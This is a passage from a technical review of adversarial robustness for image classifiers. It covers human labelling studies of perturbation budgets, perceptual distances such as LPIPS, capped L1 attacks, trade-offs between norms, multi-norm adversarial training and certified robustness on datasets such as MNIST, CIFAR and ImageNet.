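*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a larger survey that asked 330 people whether each of 50 images had been altered. None of these tests asked what the images showed, so they add to the findings of Sen and colleagues but don't replace the labelling study.

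### Changes that alter the correct answer

An invariance-based adversarial example changes an input's correct label but not the model's prediction, which is the reverse of the usual kind. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 without limiting the size of the change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) requires the change to fit within a norm budget. In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model trained to ignore changes of that size still classifies the image as a 3.

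Their attack takes a digit and searches the training data for the closest example of a different digit, using small rotations and shifts to align them. For L0, it groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies only some of them, since part of the difference is often enough to change the digit. This stage uses no model. The researchers made 100 examples for each norm and budget, and one of them also edited 50 digits by hand within the L∞ limits. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

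| Budget | Automatic attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | – |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One model they tested came with a proof that it would give the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. (The paper's introduction says 60%.) On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. **The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even where people would change it.**

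The defended models were too insensitive. Among the automatic examples at 0.3 that changed people's answers, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. This follows almost directly from how adversarial training works. The percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with a range of budgets and found that those with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained with L∞ budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one.

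A budget small enough to exclude changes that alter an input's meaning can also exclude larger changes that preserve it. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.35, while thickening its strokes, which leaves it a 3, has size 0.9. A model that is robust only up to 0.3 may still fail on the thicker 3, but one that is robust up to 0.9 must call the 5 a 3. No budget in that norm includes the thicker 3 and excludes the 5, for much the same reason that no fixed norm could handle the loan applicant who turns 18.

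Tramèr and colleagues explain that such insensitive models do well on ordinary test digits because the digits in MNIST are centred and upright, so a model can rely on shortcuts that people don't use. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, even after L∞ changes of up to 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but the ones trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

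Photographs have the same problem when the allowed change is large enough. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. Replacing an object that covers few pixels takes only a small L2 change.

### Whether the usual budgets are small enough

A supporter of norms can reply that a norm is adequate if every change within a small bound leaves the correct label unchanged, even if many harmless changes fall outside that bound. The norm doesn't have to measure similarity in general. On this view, the MNIST results show only that 0.3 is too large a bound for handwritten digits, and the L2 change of 19 is irrelevant to a model tested at an L2 bound of 0.5.

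The reply is reasonable, so the standard budgets need their own test. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran one for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of their team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

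The human raters labelled about 64% of these images correctly, an accuracy about 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

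If these figures are right, the attack made about 7% of the 10,000 test images unrecognisable, and excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The true share is probably somewhat lower. The network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so it got about 630 of the 2,629 wrong without any attack, and some of the 727 may have been unclear to begin with. The panel was also small, with three colleagues and a model.

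Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, close to the 90% at which they predict larger models and more data will stop helping. But they assume people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. The attacks also targeted the network, so the estimate doesn't measure how robust people are. The two numbers may well agree by coincidence, although the invalid images are good evidence that a perfect score is neither possible nor desirable.

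Whether a change alters what people see depends on the attacked model as much as on the budget. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. The changes had an L2 budget of at most 30, which is about 20 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. At that budget, changes designed to fool an ordinary network barely affected people, but those designed to fool an adversarially trained network made them abandon the original category about 90% of the time.

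Changes aimed at a particular category led people to pick it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers.

These results suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely more on the features that people use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it. A budget that is too small to change an image's meaning in attacks on ordinary networks can therefore be large enough to change it in attacks on robust ones. Researchers may have missed the problem at 8/255 for years because attacks could easily fool their networks without changing what a picture showed.

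The supporter's reply therefore fails for MNIST at L∞ budgets of 0.3 and above, and at L0 budgets of about 26 pixels. It holds for most, but not all, CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. None of these labelling studies tested the usual CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5. That budget probably leaves the meaning of nearly all photographs unchanged, though an attacker could concentrate it on a few pixels.

### Replacing the norm with a learned distance

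Another response is to look for a better measure of similarity. The best known is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, which compares two images by how a neural network responds to them:

1. Run both images through a network trained to classify images, and record its activations at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, rescale the activations so that they have an L2 norm of 1.
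3. Subtract one image's activations from the other's, multiply each difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgements about which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. LPIPS is close to a weighted, squared L2 distance between a network's activations instead of between pixels. It can tolerate small shifts because activations in later layers summarise whole regions of the picture. It is also differentiable, so attackers and defenders can use it with gradient methods.

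*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports average LPIPS values of 0.067 for an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the picture, and 0.006 for saving it as a nearly lossless JPEG. Measured by L∞, the crop would probably be a far larger change than the attack, because pixels near sharp edges change a lot when the picture shifts. Their LPIPS values are similar, which seems closer to how a viewer would judge them.

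LPIPS is vulnerable to attack because a neural network calculates it. Someone who knows the network can follow its gradient to find a faint change that makes LPIPS large, or adjust a visibly different picture until its LPIPS distance from the original is small. The second attack is more dangerous for a test that limits perturbations by their LPIPS distance, because it lets through changes that people would notice.

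Sen and colleagues' experiment shows how a network distance can exaggerate a change. They measured L2 distance in the last hidden layer of the Inception V3 network. When people first noticed 288 scattered red changes in the macaw picture, the typical distance was 1.8. When they first noticed a perturbation designed to fool the same network, it was 13.6, more than seven times as large. LPIPS uses several layers and fitted weights, so it may exaggerate less, but it depends on the same kind of activations.

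Conversely, a network can have nearly the same internal activations for inputs that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that this often happens in ordinary networks, and evidence that such pairs are hard to find for adversarially trained ones, at least when similarity is measured on the final scores. A version of LPIPS based on an adversarially trained network might therefore be harder to fool, although it could still miss changes that the network misses.

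Simpler formulas such as SSIM don't solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, and the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, where 1 means identical. Adding random noise to the same photograph, which leaves the person recognisable, gave 0.87. The slightly moved horse had an SSIM of 0.36.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance perfect if every image with the same correct label as the original is closer to it than any image with a different label. A defender with such a distance would hardly need the model they were defending, because they could label a new picture by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the nearest. A distance could fall well short of this standard and still improve on L2.

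### Finding a safe budget

To settle which budgets are safe, researchers would have to test several in each norm, from well below the standard budgets to well above them. At each one, they would try to change what people see, both by attacking strongly robust networks and by editing inputs by hand. Attacking only ordinary networks would make the budgets look safer than they are.

Each rater should see only one version of a picture and say what it shows, with "unclear" as a possible answer. Other raters should label the originals, so pictures that were unclear before the change don't count against the norm. A separate group could say whether they notice any change, since an attacker may want to avoid detection even when the label stays the same.

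Testing more pictures matters more than testing more budgets. If people's labels stay the same for all 300 pictures in a random sample, the researchers can be 95% confident that their attacks change the label on fewer than 1% of such pictures at that budget. A better attack might change more. If some pictures change meaning at a budget that leaves most unchanged, a separate limit for each picture would be better than a lower limit for all of them, because a tiny bird in a large sky takes a much smaller change to erase than one that fills the frame.

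## Whether results in one norm hold in another

Attacks on ordinary networks carry over from one norm to another to a large extent, because an attacker can often find one perturbation that is small in several norms at once. Defences carry over much less reliably, so researchers can't assume that a model robust in one norm is robust in the others, or choose a norm only because it is the easiest to work with.

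### Attacks that are small in three norms

Shirian and colleagues ran L1 attacks with a tight cap on how far each feature could move, which gives good evidence on whether an attack needs a particular shape. Against ordinary models, the capped attacks kept a median 97% of their success. The L1 budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 categories) and 20 for ImageNet.

A perturbation within both an L1 limit and a cap on each change (an L∞ limit) must also have a small L2 norm. Each squared change is at most the size of that change times the cap, so the squared L2 norm is at most the L1 norm times the cap. With an L1 limit of 4 and a cap of 8/255, the L2 norm is at most √(4 × 8/255), or about 0.35.

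Every such perturbation fits within the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Against one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the APGD attack succeeded on 93% of images under both limits, compared with 97% under the L1 limit alone. A good test in any of the three norms would have shown that this network was vulnerable.

The attacks stayed sparse under the cap, though they were less sparse than without it. To check that the capped attacks weren't simply making smaller changes, the researchers reran the uncapped attack on each image with the same L1 norm that the capped one had used. For APGD on CIFAR-10, the median effective support was 90 with the cap and 37 without it, out of 3,072 values. On ImageNet, it was about 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it, out of 150,528.

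In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had an effective support of about 1,200. Attackers therefore don't need to make large changes to single features, but this result doesn't show that they could spread the same L1 total over a whole image.

### Capping during the search or afterwards

These results depend on applying the cap during the attack's search. Suppose an attack step would change three features by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with an L1 budget of 0.8 and a cap of 0.4. An ordinary L1 projection subtracts 0.3 from each change and sets any negative result to zero, which leaves 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Clipping these to the cap afterwards gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which leaves a quarter of the budget unused.

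Projecting onto both limits together subtracts only 0.15 before applying the cap. The result is 0.4, 0.35 and 0.05, which uses the whole budget. The attack then computes the gradient at the new point and continues, so it can also change features it had left unchanged.

On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255, APGD succeeded 92% of the time when the cap applied throughout the search and 47% when the researchers clipped the finished perturbation. For FMN, a minimum-norm attack, the figures were 92% and 4%. Clipping probably reduces FMN's success more because FMN is designed to stop just past the decision boundary, where removing almost any part of the perturbation can restore the original label. Someone who tested only clipped perturbations would wrongly conclude that L1 attacks need large changes to single features.

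### What the searches missed

Any perturbation that obeys a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect attack would never do better with the cap. But against ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Without the cap, APGD must have missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the images.

This weakens the 97% figure, because Shirian and colleagues measure retained success against the uncapped result. At 4/255, the cap they selected for APGD on this network, the attack succeeded on 67.25% of images. That is 106% of its uncapped success, but only 85% of the 78.75% it reached at a looser cap. Measured the second way, none of their three attacks on ViT-B/16 kept 95% of its success at its selected cap.

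More searching reduces the problem. Against ResNet-50, running APGD five times instead of once raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4% without a cap, and from 92.7% to 94.4% with a cap of 64/255. The problem is probably also smaller on CIFAR-10, where APGD alone succeeded on 96.2% of a sample of 1,000 images and the full AutoAttack ensemble on 98.5%.

The capped attacks also used the exact joint projection, while the uncapped ones kept their original projections. Some of the retained success may therefore come from better projection code, especially for the third attack, SLIDE. Running the new projection without a cap would separate the effect of the code from that of the cap.

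### Capped attacks on robust models

Adversarially trained models gave less regular results. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, APGD kept almost all its success with a cap of 32/255, although it succeeded on fewer than 9% of images even without the cap. On a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together, the tightest cap that kept 95% of the success was 64/255.

On two models trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This makes sense, since a tight cap limits the attacker to small changes to each feature, which the models were trained to resist. Their training didn't cover larger changes to a few features.

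SLIDE seems to contradict this, because it kept all its success on the ImageNet model with a cap of 4/255. But it succeeded on only 6% of images, compared with 21% for APGD. These were probably the images that were easiest to attack, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

### Norms between L1 and L2

Researchers can also vary the norm itself, since p doesn't have to be a whole number. For the earlier linear model with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), the smallest L1.5 attack changes the features in the ratio 16:4:4:1, the squares of the weights. Its effective support is 2.2, compared with 3.24 for L2 and 1 for L1.

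Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network designs and four image datasets. For each network, dataset and p, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal value. This is a sensible way to compare norms, because the same numerical budget allows very different perturbations in L1 and L2.

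They scored each attack on two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness. One of the sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, rescales effective support so that it is 1 when only one feature changes and 0 when all features change equally. The smoothness measures compare a perturbation with a blurred, filtered or locally approximated version of itself. The two versions are similar if neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts.

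They conclude that p between 1.3 and 1.5 gives the best balance. The best value was usually about 1.3 for convolutional networks and often 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, two common designs for image classifiers.

The scoring method is very likely to pick a middle value of p. It rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the tested values of p, then picks the p whose lowest score is highest. Sparsity generally falls and smoothness generally rises as p increases, so L1 tends to score badly on smoothness and L2 on sparsity. If both trends were straight lines, the method would choose 1.5 on every dataset. The finding is therefore weak evidence that an attacker should prefer 1.5 to 1 or 2.

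The smoothness measures, as printed, also depend on the perturbation's size. Doubling a perturbation doubles its difference from its blurred version, so it counts as less smooth even though its pattern is the same. Attacks with p near 1 tend to produce perturbations with larger L2 norms, which could make them look rougher than they are. Dividing each perturbation by its L2 norm before measuring smoothness would largely solve this.

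### The effect of the attack algorithm

Eilers and colleagues used Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW) for most values of p. AFW works only when p is above 1, so they used L1-APGD at exactly 1 and started AFW at 1.01. Sparsity and smoothness both changed sharply between the two algorithms.

The difference between the norms can't explain such a jump, because even for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation's L1 norm is at most about 13% larger than its L1.01 norm. The two algorithms evidently find perturbations of different shapes under almost the same constraint.

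The paper is inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser attacks. It names L1-APGD in one sentence, but AFW in an earlier passage and in the rest of the same discussion. It also reports that AFW altered fewer pixels on most models, so the sentence naming L1-APGD is probably a mistake.

They also found a peak in sparsity near p = 1.3, and attribute it mainly to the change of algorithm. But AFW produced all the attacks from p = 1.01 upwards, so the change can't explain why sparsity falls again as p drops from 1.3 to 1.01. AFW may simply search less well as p approaches 1, where they report numerical instability. A weaker search needs a larger budget to cut accuracy to a third, and may alter more pixels.

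After adversarial training, attacks with p near 1 had to alter almost the whole image. This seems to conflict with the capped attacks, which needed large changes to single features on L∞-trained models. But Eilers and colleagues trained their models on attacks with p between 1 and 2, including sparse ones. **The shape an attacker needs depends on which attacks the defender trained against.**

### Why L∞ and L1 robustness can conflict

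Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their proof uses an artificial dataset with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.036 times the label. One of them alone is almost useless, but the sign of their sum gives the correct label about 98% of the time. An attacker can reverse the means of all the weak features with a change whose L∞ norm is 0.072 and whose L1 norm is about 222. Flipping the strong feature from 1 to −1 is a change of 2 in both norms, so it is the smaller change in L1 but not in L∞.

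A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack, and one that uses only the faint features resists the L1 attack. No classifier can resist both, because the attacks can make inputs with opposite labels look alike. If the L∞ attack reverses the faint features of an input labelled +1, and the L1 attack flips the strong feature of an input labelled −1, then in both inputs the strong feature usually points to +1 and the faint ones lean towards −1.

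The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong on one as often as it is right on the other. Its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual. In this example, the L2 norms of the two attacks are 2 and about 4. Both values stay the same as more faint features are added, if each feature becomes fainter so that the sum stays equally accurate.

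Tramèr and Boneh accept that real data is much more complicated than this. When they trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 against several kinds of attack at once, the networks usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error on each attack than networks trained against that attack alone. This loss of robustness is real, but much smaller than the worst case in the proof.

On the digits, however, a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks classified only 52% correctly under attacks that don't use gradients. It had learned to resist L∞ attacks while hiding the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks relied on. A network can do this by rounding each pixel to black or white, which cancels an L∞ change of 0.3 but leaves a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An L1 attack then has no gradient to follow, even if completely changing a few pixels would fool the network.

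### Training against several norms

Union accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under attacks in every tested norm. We can't calculate it from the separate accuracies. If a model classifies 60% of inputs correctly under L2 attacks and 50% under L∞ attacks, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many inputs fail under both.

Tramèr and Boneh trained either on the most damaging attack for each input or on all the attacks together. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the norms in a single search. At each step, it computes the best L1, L2 and L∞ steps, projects each result back within that norm's limit, and keeps the one that increases the model's loss most.

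On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.03 in L∞, this gave a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the simpler methods. On handwritten digits it gave 58.4%, compared with 42.1%. The CIFAR-10 figure may be too high, because Croce and Hein later showed that L1 attacks of that period were weaker than they should have been.

*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses separate specialists instead of training one set of weights to resist every type of attack. Zhang and Wang train one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, then find a curve of networks between them that also resist attacks. From this curve they take several specialist versions of the most important layers and train a router to choose one version for each input.

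The next table compares this method with Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent (MSD) and with ERMC, an earlier method that picks a single network from such a curve. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly under AutoAttack for the three norms. ImageNet-100 is a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 categories.

| Data and method | Unaltered | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
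| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.7 | 17.4 | 35.9 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.7 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.2 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.9 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.6 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 39.7 |

The CIFAR-100 budgets were 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. For ImageNet-100, they were 75, 2.0 and 4/255.

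Union accuracy is close to the lowest single-norm accuracy in every row. For Robust CurveMoE, more than 92% of the images that resisted the L∞ attack also resisted the other two. At these budgets, resisting L∞ is a fairly good sign of resisting L1 and L2. This pattern applies only to models trained against all three norms, and a larger L1 or L2 budget could reverse it.

The new method's advantage may not be real. Zhang and Wang also designed an L∞ attack that pushes the router towards the L1 specialist while making that specialist fail. Accuracy fell to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, below the union accuracies in the table. If this attack kept to the same L∞ budget, as it appears to have, the method's true union accuracy can't be higher than these figures. That would put it below both rivals' reported accuracies on CIFAR-100 and less than one point above ERMC's on ImageNet-100.

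They also tried including specialists that were less robust in the other norms. On ImageNet-100, one resulting model classified 47.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack's L∞ attack but only 15.7% under the attack on the router. An evaluation using only AutoAttack would have ranked this model above the safer one.

### Why union figures are hard to compare

Attacking every training image in three norms takes about three times as much computation as attacking it in one. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a method that reduces the computation by picking one norm for each small batch of images. Papers also use different perturbation budgets. *S2O* (2026) reports state-of-the-art union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. One allows 2/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, the other allows 8/255 in L∞ and 1.5 in L2, and both allow 12 in L1.

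Papers define "union" accuracy differently. *Generalist++* (2025) averages L∞ and L2 accuracy, while most researchers count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack. Averaging would give Robust CurveMoE 28.1% on CIFAR-100 instead of 18.2%. It would also give 30% to a model that resisted L2 attacks on 60% of images and L∞ attacks on none, although an attacker who could choose the norm would always fool that model.

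### Certificates in several norms

A robustness certificate in one norm, such as an L2 certificate from random noise, guarantees little in another. A network could still be robust in both norms, but showing this would take a separate proof for each.

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, trained networks to be easy to certify in L∞ and L2 together. During training, they compute interval bounds by starting with a range of values for each feature and calculating the resulting range at each layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no perturbation in the starting range can change the answer.

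The next table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ (8/255) | L2 (0.5) | L1 (1.0) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Half of each batch in each norm | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| Full method, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Full method, starting from an L∞ model | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

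The first two rows show how badly certificates can transfer. Training for L2 gave the best certified accuracy in L2 and L1 but none at all in L∞. Joint training raised the union figure from 3.5% to 29.3%. (The abstract says it improves union robustness "to 25.8%", but that is the gain in percentage points.)

The best union result came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered images from 51.8% to 40.2%. Giving each norm half of every batch achieved most of the gain without that drop.

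A certificate may fail because the calculated bounds are too loose, even when no successful attack exists, so the zeros don't mean that an attacker could fool the L2-trained network on every image. The table shows that proofs don't carry over between norms, but it doesn't show whether robustness does.

These results also depend on the choice of budget. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 categories, the L∞-trained network had a certified accuracy of 19.4% in both L∞ and L2. The L∞ budget was 1/255 and the L2 budget 36/255, much smaller than on CIFAR-10. The certified L1 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 is a twelfth of the one Maini and colleagues used, so the two sets of union figures aren't comparable.

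Joint training also helped with changes that no norm describes well. Jiang and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 networks against three sets of small rotations and other image transformations. Average certified accuracy was 28.1% for the L∞-trained network, 12.2% for the L2-trained one, and 34.9% for one trained on a weighted sum of the two losses. The L2-trained network did best on plain rotations of up to ten degrees but had no certified accuracy on the other two sets. A good result on one transformation may therefore not carry over to another.

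### How to test whether robustness carries over

For a fair test, researchers would train several networks of the same design, one against each norm and one against all of them. They would then run strong minimum-norm attacks in L0, L1, L2 and L∞ on every image, repeating each search from several starting points. They would also design extra attacks for any defence with unusual parts, such as a router.

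They should then pool the successful perturbations for each image, measure each one in every norm, and keep the smallest size in each norm. An L1 search may find a smaller L2 change than the L2 search did. Pooling would also stop a capped attack from appearing to do better than an uncapped one, because every success of the capped attack would count for both.

If the networks ranked in the same order in every norm over a wide range of budgets, testing in one norm would be enough to choose between them. If L∞-trained networks instead ranked first in L∞ and last in L1, as expected from the trade-off, a benchmark in one norm would mislead anyone who expected attacks in another. Defenders who face both kinds of attack would still need the union accuracy at their own budgets, because two networks with the same accuracy in every norm can differ widely in how many images at least one of the attacks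 succeeds on.
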